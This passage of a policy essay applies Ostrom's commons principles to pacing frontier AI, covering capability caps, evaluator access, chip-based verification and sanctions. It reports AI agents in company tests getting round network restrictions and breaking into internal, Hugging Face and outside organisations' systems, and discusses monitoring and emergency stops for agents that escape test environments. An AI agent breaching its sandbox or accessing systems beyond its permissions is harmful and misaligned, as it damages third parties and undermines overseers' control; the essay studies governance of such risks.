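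Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75. If the leading companies' models behave in the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, a cap on loss alone could at most halve the speed of progress. The reduction would probably be smaller, because companies would put more effort into everything the cap did not cover.

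Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a first standard that companies could improve later. They worry more about an overhang, meaning progress that companies have made but are not allowed to use. Researchers would keep finding better training methods while the cap stopped them from building better models. If someone leaked or stole those methods, an outsider or a member that left the pact could advance quickly. As with the fishers, the members' restraint would leave behind something that others could take. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on better pretraining methods, but it is harder to police what researchers discover than what a company trains.

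An agreed limit would at least be easy to see, unlike the uncertain thresholds under which Barrett and Dannenberg's groups failed. But a limit such as 0.70 is set by agreement, and crossing it to 0.69 would not be certain to cause disaster, so a penalty would be needed to deter a company tempted to cross it.

### Whether equal limits are fair

Ostrom's second principle also calls for a fair return on contributions, and Garrido-Merchán warns that a commons is unstable if its burdens are unrelated to its benefits. Rules that treat every AI company alike can still affect leaders and followers very differently.

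Suppose a leader has a capability score of 160, a follower has 150, and each gains 10 points a year. The table shows what their scores would be after 18 months under different rules.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 175 | 165 | 10 |
| Both slow to half speed | 167.5 | 157.5 | 10 |
| A wait that slows only the leader, to half speed | 167.5 | 165 | 2.5 |
| Both must stop at 165 | 165 | 165 | 0 |

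Slowing everyone by the same proportion preserves the leader's advantage, much as the winter-feed rule in Törbel let a farmer with more hay send more cows to the alp. A common ceiling is harder on the leader, who has to stop after six months, while the follower can keep going for another year. Amodei's waiting period could fall anywhere between the two. It would close the gap between leader and follower if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, and would preserve more of the gap if every new model had to wait.

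How a proposal divides the slowdown matters for judging the motives behind it. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader who proposes that everyone slow down by the same proportion deserves to be suspected of self-interest. One who proposes a common ceiling, or a wait that falls mainly on the company in front, is offering to give up part of its lead in capability. But it may keep its customers, chips and brand, and newcomers would lose the chance to win business by building something far better.

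If the danger comes mostly from the most capable model, there is a good case for making the leader hold back most. Letting followers catch up could also make them more careful, since players who fell behind in the laboratory race were more inclined to take risks. The leader will object that it has paid for much of the research, including safety research that benefits its rivals. It also has to trust its rivals to stop at the ceiling. Once every company is at the ceiling, any of them could take the lead by cheating, and a leader that had given up a ten-point advantage would no longer have time to respond.

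## Monitoring that users can trust

A company that stops at an agreed ceiling needs a way to know that its rivals have stopped too. Ostrom's fourth principle requires monitors to watch both the resource and its users, and to be users themselves or answer to them. On a shared pasture, guards must check the grass as well as count the cattle. Guards who do both but report only to a distant ministry still fail the test, because the villagers can't dismiss one who takes bribes or sleeps through the night.

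### Why watching is cheap on a canal

In an irrigation rotation, the person who watches for cheating is the one with the most to lose from it. Suppose each farmer gets the water for an hour at a fixed time, and one farmer runs 15 minutes over. The next farmer bears the whole loss, a quarter of his water. He sees the theft because he is already there, waiting to open his own gate the moment his turn begins. His neighbour's presence likewise keeps him from starting early. Ostrom pointed out that neither farmer has to use extra resources for monitoring.

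Suppose ten crews share a stock of fish, and one secretly lands 9 tonnes too many. Each of the other nine loses about a tonne, so each has little reason to be on the dock when the boat comes in. A crew that spent its evenings watching the dock would do all the work and get a ninth of the benefit.

The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, took turns at fishing spots, much as farmers along a canal take turns with the water. Each September they drew lots for a list of named spots, and each day every boat moved one spot along, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. If a crew took a good spot out of turn, the crew assigned to it that day would find them there. The other crews would back the assigned crew, since they wanted the same protection on their own days.

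Neighbours aren't always enough, even on a canal, and Castellón relied heavily on guards as well.

### Evidence from forests and water supplies

Forest users don't wait their turn at a gate, where they could watch each other, so someone has to patrol the forest. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied who does this in the Bale Mountains of Ethiopia, where 49 groups of herders manage forests together.

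The researchers had 679 members of these groups play a game in anonymous pairs. Each player got six one-birr notes and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers increased the pot by half and split it equally, so each note put in returned 0.75 birr to each player. Two players who put in everything ended with 9 birr each, and two who put in nothing kept 6. But each player earned more by keeping the notes, whatever the other did.

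The players also said how much they would give for each amount their partner might give. About a third were conditional cooperators, who gave more if their partner did. They made up anywhere from none to 88 per cent of a group. Groups with a larger share of them had healthier forests, measured by the number of promising young trees per hectare. Conditional cooperators also spent about 32 hours a month on patrol, roughly 50 per cent more than free riders.

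This fits Ostrom's account of conditional promises, but a correlation across 49 groups can't by itself show that the patrols saved the trees. In Rustagi's later paper on Ethiopian forests, *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*, rules helped where civic-minded users enforced them, but the benefit appeared only in young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, and not in conifers, which cattle avoid. Better soil or more rain would probably have helped both, so the difference is evidence that enforcement mattered.

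The strongest evidence comes from experiments that assigned monitoring to communities at random. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports coordinated trials in six countries, covering water in Brazil, China and Costa Rica and forests in Liberia, Peru and Uganda. Researchers assigned 400 communities to a monitoring programme and compared them with 347 that did not get it. The programme held workshops, helped each community choose and train monitors, gave the monitors some incentive, and shared the monitors' findings with the other users.

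Most of the 400 communities monitored their shared resource regularly over the following year. Across the six countries, people used less of the resource, knew more about its condition and were more satisfied with how it was managed. These effects were modest. In Peru, monitors received satellite alerts about tree loss and were paid to patrol. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen found that the programme cut forest loss there by about half in its first year and by about a fifth in its second.

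Villages with poor forests may hire more guards, which can make monitoring look ineffective, but the trials avoided this bias by assigning monitoring at random. They show that outsiders can introduce monitoring and that it helps. But the trials gave communities no new powers to exclude or punish anyone, and the modest results are about what one would expect from adopting only one of the principles.

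### What there is to watch in AI

A monitor can see who is taking water from a canal, and how much, with one look at the gate, but someone monitoring AI would need to watch three separate things.

| What to watch | Canal equivalent | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's conduct, such as what it trains and with what safeguards | Whether a farmer keeps to his turn | Its own staff and anyone they let in |
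| The model's abilities | How much water the gate lets through | The developer first, and outsiders after release |
| The state of the shared risk | The level of the river | Nobody has the whole picture |

AI companies have a stronger motive to watch one another than the ten fishing crews do, because there are only a few companies and one that cheats may take customers directly from the others. But they can't see one another's training runs. Each company trains its models on chips it owns or rents, in buildings its rivals can't enter, and it doesn't have to wait for another company to finish before it starts. No scheduler meters all the companies' jobs, as one does on a public cluster.

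Distillation is a partial exception. Anthropic could detect it because the Chinese developers it accused had to use Anthropic's own service. Training a forbidden model from scratch doesn't require using another company's service, so it can't be detected this way.

Rivals can also test one another's products, but released products give a late and incomplete picture because developers use their best models internally first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of its unreleased models rule out that reading. They are also part of the reason the estimated rate of improvement rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier level.

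Even a developer can miss what its own models are doing. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Say No?*, engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic discover these cases, but Anthropic had to do the search itself.

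The shared risk is the hardest to observe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science can support them. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may show only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

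An outside group that can inspect several companies at once is the closest equivalent to a gauge in the river. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave the evaluator access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. An evaluator with such access could tell each company whether the others were keeping their promises without revealing the others' models. But the pilot covered only one month and looked only at risks from AI agents that the companies used themselves.

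### METR inside Anthropic

Later that year, METR took its most detailed look at one company, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for any limit on how quickly models may help build their successors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

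METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's combined index of test scores, which had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

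Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

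Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is self-serving, but also a real problem for any agreement to slow down. The syndic of a canal can announce how much water a farmer took without teaching anyone a better way to irrigate, but details of how Anthropic made its research faster might help a rival do the same. The evidence that would best reassure the other members of a pact could therefore also help them race.

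An evaluator can get round this by seeing the evidence and publishing only its conclusions, provided people trust it. METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. In May 2026, a METR review found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey with questions that were too coarse. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current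 ones, so METR's review may or may not have influenced the decision.

The terms of access have also improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication. They saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic neither blocked nor redacted their review. In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Altman committed OpenAI to doing the same.

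Anthropic began carrying out this promise in October, shortly after signing the White House Accord, which calls for outside auditors or evaluators. It gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, but could still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) adds that their access nearly matches that of Anthropic's own risk team and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. METR has also tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents.

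Even when an evaluator has an employee's pass, the company still decides what the evaluator may examine. During the autumn assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving its models and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. How a company divides its compute would be one of the more useful things to know for a pact on pacing.

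### Monitors that don't need an invitation

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies, fine those that refuse to cooperate and, if the documents don't settle the matter, evaluate the model itself. It may require access to the model through the developer's API or other technical means, including the source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

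This is a much stronger position than METR's, but it has a large gap because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers disagree about how far that exemption reaches, and it could cover the unreleased models where signs of acceleration first appear. The Commission's inspectors also have no right to enter a data centre in Texas or Beijing just because someone there may be training something dangerous. Stern warned that a global commons needs global monitoring, since otherwise the damaging activity can move to wherever nobody is checking.

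Chips that record their own use may offer a way to check training across borders. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that software built into each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced the snapshot. An inspector could then pick some chips, read their snapshots and check that they came from runs the developer had declared. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

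The inspector would need to check only a random sample of chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 registered chips and uses 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden run. If the inspector checks 300 chips at random, the chance of catching the run is about 1 − 0.99^300, or 95 per cent, provided each chip has saved a usable snapshot. This method can't detect runs on chips that aren't on the register.

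A simpler method checks where a chip is, but not what it is computing. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind, which could help detect smuggling.

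In 2025, the more ambitious systems were still mostly proposals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) described six possible layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They thought these layers could eventually let countries check one another's compliance, but said many of the technologies had yet to be built or seriously tested.

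Reinforcement learning makes the task harder because a model spends much of this training stage producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining to encourage this kind of training, but a system designed to spot large pretraining runs could miss it.

Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites under a 1987 treaty. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, and the two governments negotiated for years before allowing inspections.

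### To whom the monitors answer

Stern wanted monitors who are independent and answer to everyone affected. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for similar independence, saying that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR does well on financial independence. It took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, although the company gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. During this period, one member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Such conflicts will be hard to avoid in a field with so few experts.

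Operational independence is more doubtful, because METR can't study a company's internal models without the company's permission, whereas a canal guard can patrol without permission from suspected thieves. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

Accountability is weaker still. In Valencia, a syndic who appointed bad guards could lose the next election. Nobody outside METR has similar power over it. Rival developers and the public can read its reports and stop believing them, but they can't appoint its staff, tell it what to examine or see the evidence it saw. METR is more independent than Ostrom's guards were but less accountable. The Commission is easier to hold to account because the European Parliament can question it and force it to resign, though that helps only the Europeans among the people at risk.

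A British parliamentary committee has been testing how far accountability to the public extends. On November 27, 2026, its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off.

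Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a company can keep material from competitors and still show it in confidence to a committee whose job is scrutiny. That seems right. A leak is possible, but Anthropic has already accepted that risk with METR, and members of Parliament represent people a disaster could harm. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the report.

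Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". In an Associated Press report that covered both sides, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

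The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Which account is right depends on what the three disclosed and what they had permission to disclose. A company needs to keep some information, such as customers' data, secret even from an evaluator. But employees who don't know what they may share will probably say less than they are allowed to, and the evaluator won't know what it has missed. If companies and evaluators agreed in writing, before an assessment, on what staff may share and who decides in doubtful cases, employees could speak more freely, and an outsider could more easily judge whether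 a dismissal was fair.

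## Graduated sanctions and settling disputes

When a monitor finds a breach, somebody has to decide the penalty. In 1621 the users of a common at Exel, in the Netherlands, agreed that officials would count the sheep each September and that an owner over the limit would pay 6 stuivers for each extra animal. The fine doubled for a second offence, and the users left the penalty for a third open. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) reprints this rule along with one from 1806, when the users of a common at Raalterwoold charged 2 guilders for taking manure the first time, 6 the second, and 12 each time after that.

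A small first penalty corrects someone who miscounted or misunderstood the rule without ruining them. The offender stays in the group, keeps contributing to its upkeep and still has something to lose. Officials are also more willing to fine a neighbour when the fine is small, so they do it more often, and the other members see that cheats get caught.

The evidence that penalties need to rise in this way is mixed. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) found that graduated penalties worked better than strict ones in the long term in a laboratory game about a shared resource. But *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) found that strict punishment produced more cooperation in a computer simulation when the population had a spatial structure.

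De Moor and colleagues also studied the written rules of 24 long-lived commons and found few graduated penalties. These made up about 7 per cent of the Dutch total and 1 per cent of the Spanish, and the English rules had none. More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried no penalty, while 79 per cent of the English rules carried one. The researchers suggest that Dutch and Spanish users needed fewer penalties because they had more say in the rules.

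A count of written rules probably understates how often officials were lenient. Castellón's officials, for example, charged fines far lower than the law allowed. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat written rules for graduated penalties as essential.

### When cheating doesn't pay

A member who cares only about money will keep a rule if

p(s + V) ≥ g

where p is the chance of detection, s is the fine, V is the value of the membership that a cheat would lose, and g is the gain from cheating.

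Suppose a farmer could steal water worth 10 coins, the next farmer would notice nine times in ten, and the fine is 2 coins. The expected fine is only 1.8 coins. But the right to use the canal is worth 1,000 coins, and being caught raises the farmer's chance of eventually losing it by 1 percentage point, which adds an expected loss of 10 coins. The total expected penalty is therefore 0.9 × (2 + 10) = 10.8 coins, more than the stolen water is worth. A small fine is enough here because detection is likely, the gain is small and membership is very valuable.

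Suppose an AI company could gain $500 million from a secret training run that breaks a pact. Monitors would detect it one time in four, the fine is $100 million, and a company caught cheating would lose membership worth $1.5 billion. The expected penalty is $400 million, which is less than the gain from cheating. Raising the value of membership to $2 billion would bring the expected penalty to $525 million, just enough to deter the company. Doubling the chance of detection instead would bring it to $800 million. If membership were worth nothing, the fine would have to be at least $2 billion to deter cheating.

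Membership of a pact between AI companies might well be worth little, because a company that left could still train and sell models. A canal association can cut off a member's water, and an AI pact would need something comparable to withhold, such as chips, government contracts or other members' safety research.

Monitors also accuse innocent people. If they wrongly accuse an honest member with probability f, then honesty costs f(s + V) on average, and it pays only if

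(p − f)(s + V) ≥ g

A total penalty of $2.1 billion, which was just enough to deter cheating, is too small when the false-accusation rate is 5 per cent, because 0.20 × $2.1 billion is only $420 million. The penalty must rise to $2.5 billion. Each honest company then expects to lose $125 million at every review, which could be more than the pact is worth to it.

A ladder of sanctions reduces this harm by requiring a second finding before anyone is expelled. The table shows the chance of expulsion over two reviews, assuming that the monitors' errors in one review are unrelated to those in the other.

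| Company | Expelled after one finding | Expelled after two findings |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, wrongly accused 5% of the time | 10% | 0.25% |
| Cheating, detected 25% of the time | 44% | 6% |
| Cheating, detected 90% of the time | 99% | 81% |

With five honest members, a pact that expels on the first finding of cheating has a 40 per cent chance of wrongly expelling at least one of them over two reviews. Waiting for a second finding cuts that to about 1 per cent, but lets most cheats stay if detection is poor. Graduated penalties therefore suit irrigation canals, where farmers can watch their neighbours, much better than secret training runs.

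### Fines with and without an agreement

Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this in the laboratory in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, and Ostrom (2002) summarises the results in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*. Eight players each received 10 or 25 tokens a round and divided them between a shared pool and an investment with a fixed return. The pool paid well until the group put in too much. The group would earn the most by putting in a total of 36 tokens, but if each player acted in their own interest, the group would put in 64 and earn 39 per cent of the maximum.

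In some sessions, players could talk face to face, but nobody enforced their agreements. In others, they saw how many tokens each player had put into the pool and could then pay a fee to fine another player. The display showed computer numbers instead of names, and fined players did not learn who had fined them. The table gives the results for groups with 25 tokens each, as a percentage of the most they could have earned from the pool.

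| Treatment | Yield | Yield after fees and fines | Rate of broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% | – |
| Fines, no talk | 37% | 9% | – |
| One talk, no fines | 55% | 55% | 25% |
| Talk before every round, no fines | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| One talk, fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% | – |
| A talk, then a vote in favour of fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |

When players could fine one another but not talk, overuse fell, but the fines cost so much that the group ended up worse off than with no fines. Players fined one another more than theory predicted, sometimes apparently to retaliate against people they suspected of fining them. Groups that had talked and chosen their own system of fines did best, and they spent very little on punishment.

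Talking did more than inform players of the best strategy. When another researcher only announced which strategy would earn the group the most, overuse fell for one round and then returned. Players needed to agree with one another and see that most of them were keeping the agreement. An expert body that published a safe speed for AI development might change little unless the companies also promised one another to keep to it.

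Groups that voted for fines may already have been more cooperative, so the vote may not explain all of their success. The players could also see, at no cost, exactly how much each other player had used, which AI companies can't do.

The number of tokens mattered too. With 10 tokens each, groups that talked before every round reached 99 per cent of the maximum without fines. Ostrom compares these players to farmers cutting trees with handsaws, and players with 25 tokens to farmers with chain saws, who are more tempted to cheat and do more damage when they do. By that comparison, AI companies will find it harder to rely on promises alone as their models become more powerful.

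### The penalties AI developers face

California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of its frontier AI law, depending on severity, including when a company fails to follow its own published safety plan. From January 2027, New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so its maximum penalty rises only once. But a company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in more than $1 million a day. If a state detects a quarter of violations, a $1 million fine deters only violations worth less than $250,000 to the company.

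The European Union can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. For a company with €30 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €900 million. With the same one-in-four chance of detection, that fine deters violations that would gain the company up to €225 million. The Commission can also choose a much smaller fine or make a company's own promises binding, so European law allows graduated penalties.

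Nobody knows yet how the Commission will use these powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission said on the record only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

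The harshest step so far came on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. An executive order in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Export controls restrict where a technology may go, and the department can use them without showing that a company broke a safety rule. If a company isn't told which rule it broke, it can't get the penalty eased by correcting its behavior.

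| Rung | On a long-lived commons | From governments | From rival AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A guard or neighbour complains | Requests for information | Public criticism |
| Small fine | A few pennies | Up to $1 million in California, and in New York from 2027 | None |
| Bigger fine for repetition | Double the first | Up to $3 million in New York; up to 3% of turnover in the EU | None |
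| Temporary loss of use | Officials pen up the animals | EU limits on a model's sale; the 19-day American withdrawal | Closing a rival's account |
| Expulsion | Loss of the right to graze | Removal of a model from the EU market | No binding pact to expel anyone from |

Frontier AI companies have almost no way to sanction one another. Anthropic can close accounts that a competitor uses to copy Claude, but it can't fine OpenAI or suspend its training runs for skipping a safety test. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, each company can slow only itself. Companies can sue over a broken contract, but they have not signed one that limits how fast they develop AI.

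AI companies' main way to punish a cheat is to start racing again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fear of this response keeps companies to a slower pace. But racing punishes every other company and the public along with the cheat, as if irrigators' only response to one stolen hour of water were to all open their gates. De Moor and colleagues note that game theorists once thought self-government depended on threats like this, and that Ostrom's evidence of lenient penalties for first offenses changed that view.

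### An industry code without penalties

The American chemical industry tried to govern itself without penalties. In October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care. Polls had shown that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the companies shared a reputation, much as AI companies do.

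*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a code that had more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Sanctions were weak partly because antitrust rules often limit the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

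King and Lenox compared members with non-members using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what its size and type of production would predict. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they cleaned up more slowly than non-members. The difference in pace was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, so the safer conclusion is that the programme did not speed up improvement.

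In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for which kinds of company chose to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, at a time when pollution from all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year. King and Lenox had suggested that membership could have this effect by making a company look responsible, which reduced the pressure on it to change.

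But the same two researchers found that the programme reduced accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. A different statistical method gave 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The findings on accidents and pollution are consistent if companies follow good advice when it also serves their own interests. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Similarly, a voluntary code could help AI companies secure their test environments, because a breakout embarrasses them and may damage their own systems, but it would do much less to make them give up a lead over their rivals.

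King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another. The institute has twice given the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry had few companies, like frontier AI, but regulation also limited competition between them. Frontier AI companies don't have that protection, so they probably need a regulator to back their code even more than the nuclear companies did.

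The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on outside pressure from governments or campaigning groups to discipline members.

### When the first offence could be the last

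A small first penalty makes sense only if everyone survives the first offence. One extra cow doesn't destroy a pasture, so the village can fine its owner and count the cows again next year. If a company trains a model that escapes human control, there may be no later chance to impose a heavier penalty. A larger fine doesn't solve this either, because it can't repair a catastrophe, and a company that expects to be ruined anyway has no reason to fear the fine.

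Most dangerous projects, however, involve smaller breaches first. A company might file a safety report late, skip a test, or let a model use tools before anyone checks its safeguards. A pact or a regulator could grade the penalties for these early breaches and reserve an immediate stop for acts dangerous in themselves. The Dutch town of Coevorden used graduated penalties even for immediate threats to crops and livestock. De Moor and colleagues found that 25 of its 99 graduated penalties concerned unbranded horses, badly buried carcasses, or neglected fences and ditches. The common could probably survive any one of these lapses, which left time for a second penalty. In 1617 an owner who let unbranded animals onto the common paid 1 daalder. If he had not branded them within eight days, he paid another, and if he still refused, he lost the animals.

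Small fines also work better against early breaches. Suppose skipping a report saves a company $800,000 in staff time, and the regulator notices 95 per cent of the time because a missing report is obvious. A fine of about $842,000, which is within California's limit, would then offset the saving on average. State penalties are therefore about large enough to deter late paperwork, though far too small to stop a race.

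Setting a fine for a missed safety test is harder, because skipping the test might let a company release a model weeks before its rivals. The simplest penalty is to block the release until the company has passed the test and then waited at least as long as the time it tried to save. This removes the gain, so nobody has to calculate a fine that outweighs it. A second missed test could bring a longer delay and an outside inspector, and after a third the company could lose access to new chips.

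Unlike a penalty, an immediate stop applies to a company that has done nothing wrong but has lost control of an agent. Investigators can decide afterwards whether anyone was to blame, so the bar for using it can be low. If a week's pause costs $200 million and would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion, it is worth pausing whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 in 5,000. Nobody can calculate that chance precisely, so the trigger has to be observable, such as an agent leaving its test environment or a training run passing an agreed limit.

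Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move beyond a level fixed in advance. Because the rule was written in calm conditions, nobody has to argue for a halt during a panic. The researchers also insist that a stop be tested under independent observation, since a company's claim that it could stop proves little. They find that at most AI companies, outsiders can ask questions, give warnings or publish criticism, but can't stop anything.

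Graded penalties for early breaches work much better against carelessness than against deliberate cheating, where the main problem is still detection. A company that intends to break a pact will take care to file its reports on time. A company might also meet every reporting rule and still build something dangerous that its tests miss.

Penalties can also discourage companies from looking for their own breaches. OpenAI disclosed its breakout in July, which led Anthropic to search its own records and disclose similar cases. If the Commission now imposes very large fines on both, the next company may decide not to search. But if it does nothing, companies will learn that their agents can break into other people's computers without penalty. A sensible scale would fine a company for the breach, less if it reported the breach promptly and far more if it hid what it knew. The Commission could start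 with the cases it already has, unless the law's research exemption covers them.

### A water court for AI

Before anyone can apply a penalty, people have to agree on what happened and what the rule meant. At Valencia's weekly water court, the presiding officer questions both sides in public, and the syndics of the other canals apply the fines and damages set by the rules of the canal where the dispute arose. The court records its decision but not the argument.

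Speed matters because a farmer whose crop is dying can't wait six months to learn whether he may water it. The process also has to be cheap, because nobody would hire a lawyer over a theft worth a few coins, so small offences would go unpunished and grow. The judges farm the same land under similar rules, so they understand the evidence without an expert. They also have little to gain from ruling against an honest farmer on someone else's canal.

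AI companies and their critics have nothing like this. METR can object publicly to Anthropic's redactions, but no third party can order Anthropic to restore a paragraph. When OpenAI and three of its researchers disagreed about what staff could tell an evaluator, the company decided the matter by dismissing them. Anthropic has no forum for pursuing the Chinese developers it accuses of copying its models, and its dispute with the Pentagon over a supply-chain designation has been before two American courts for months. In the European case, at least five months will have passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the opening of formal proceedings. By the time the Commission reaches a decision, the companies will probably have replaced the models involved.

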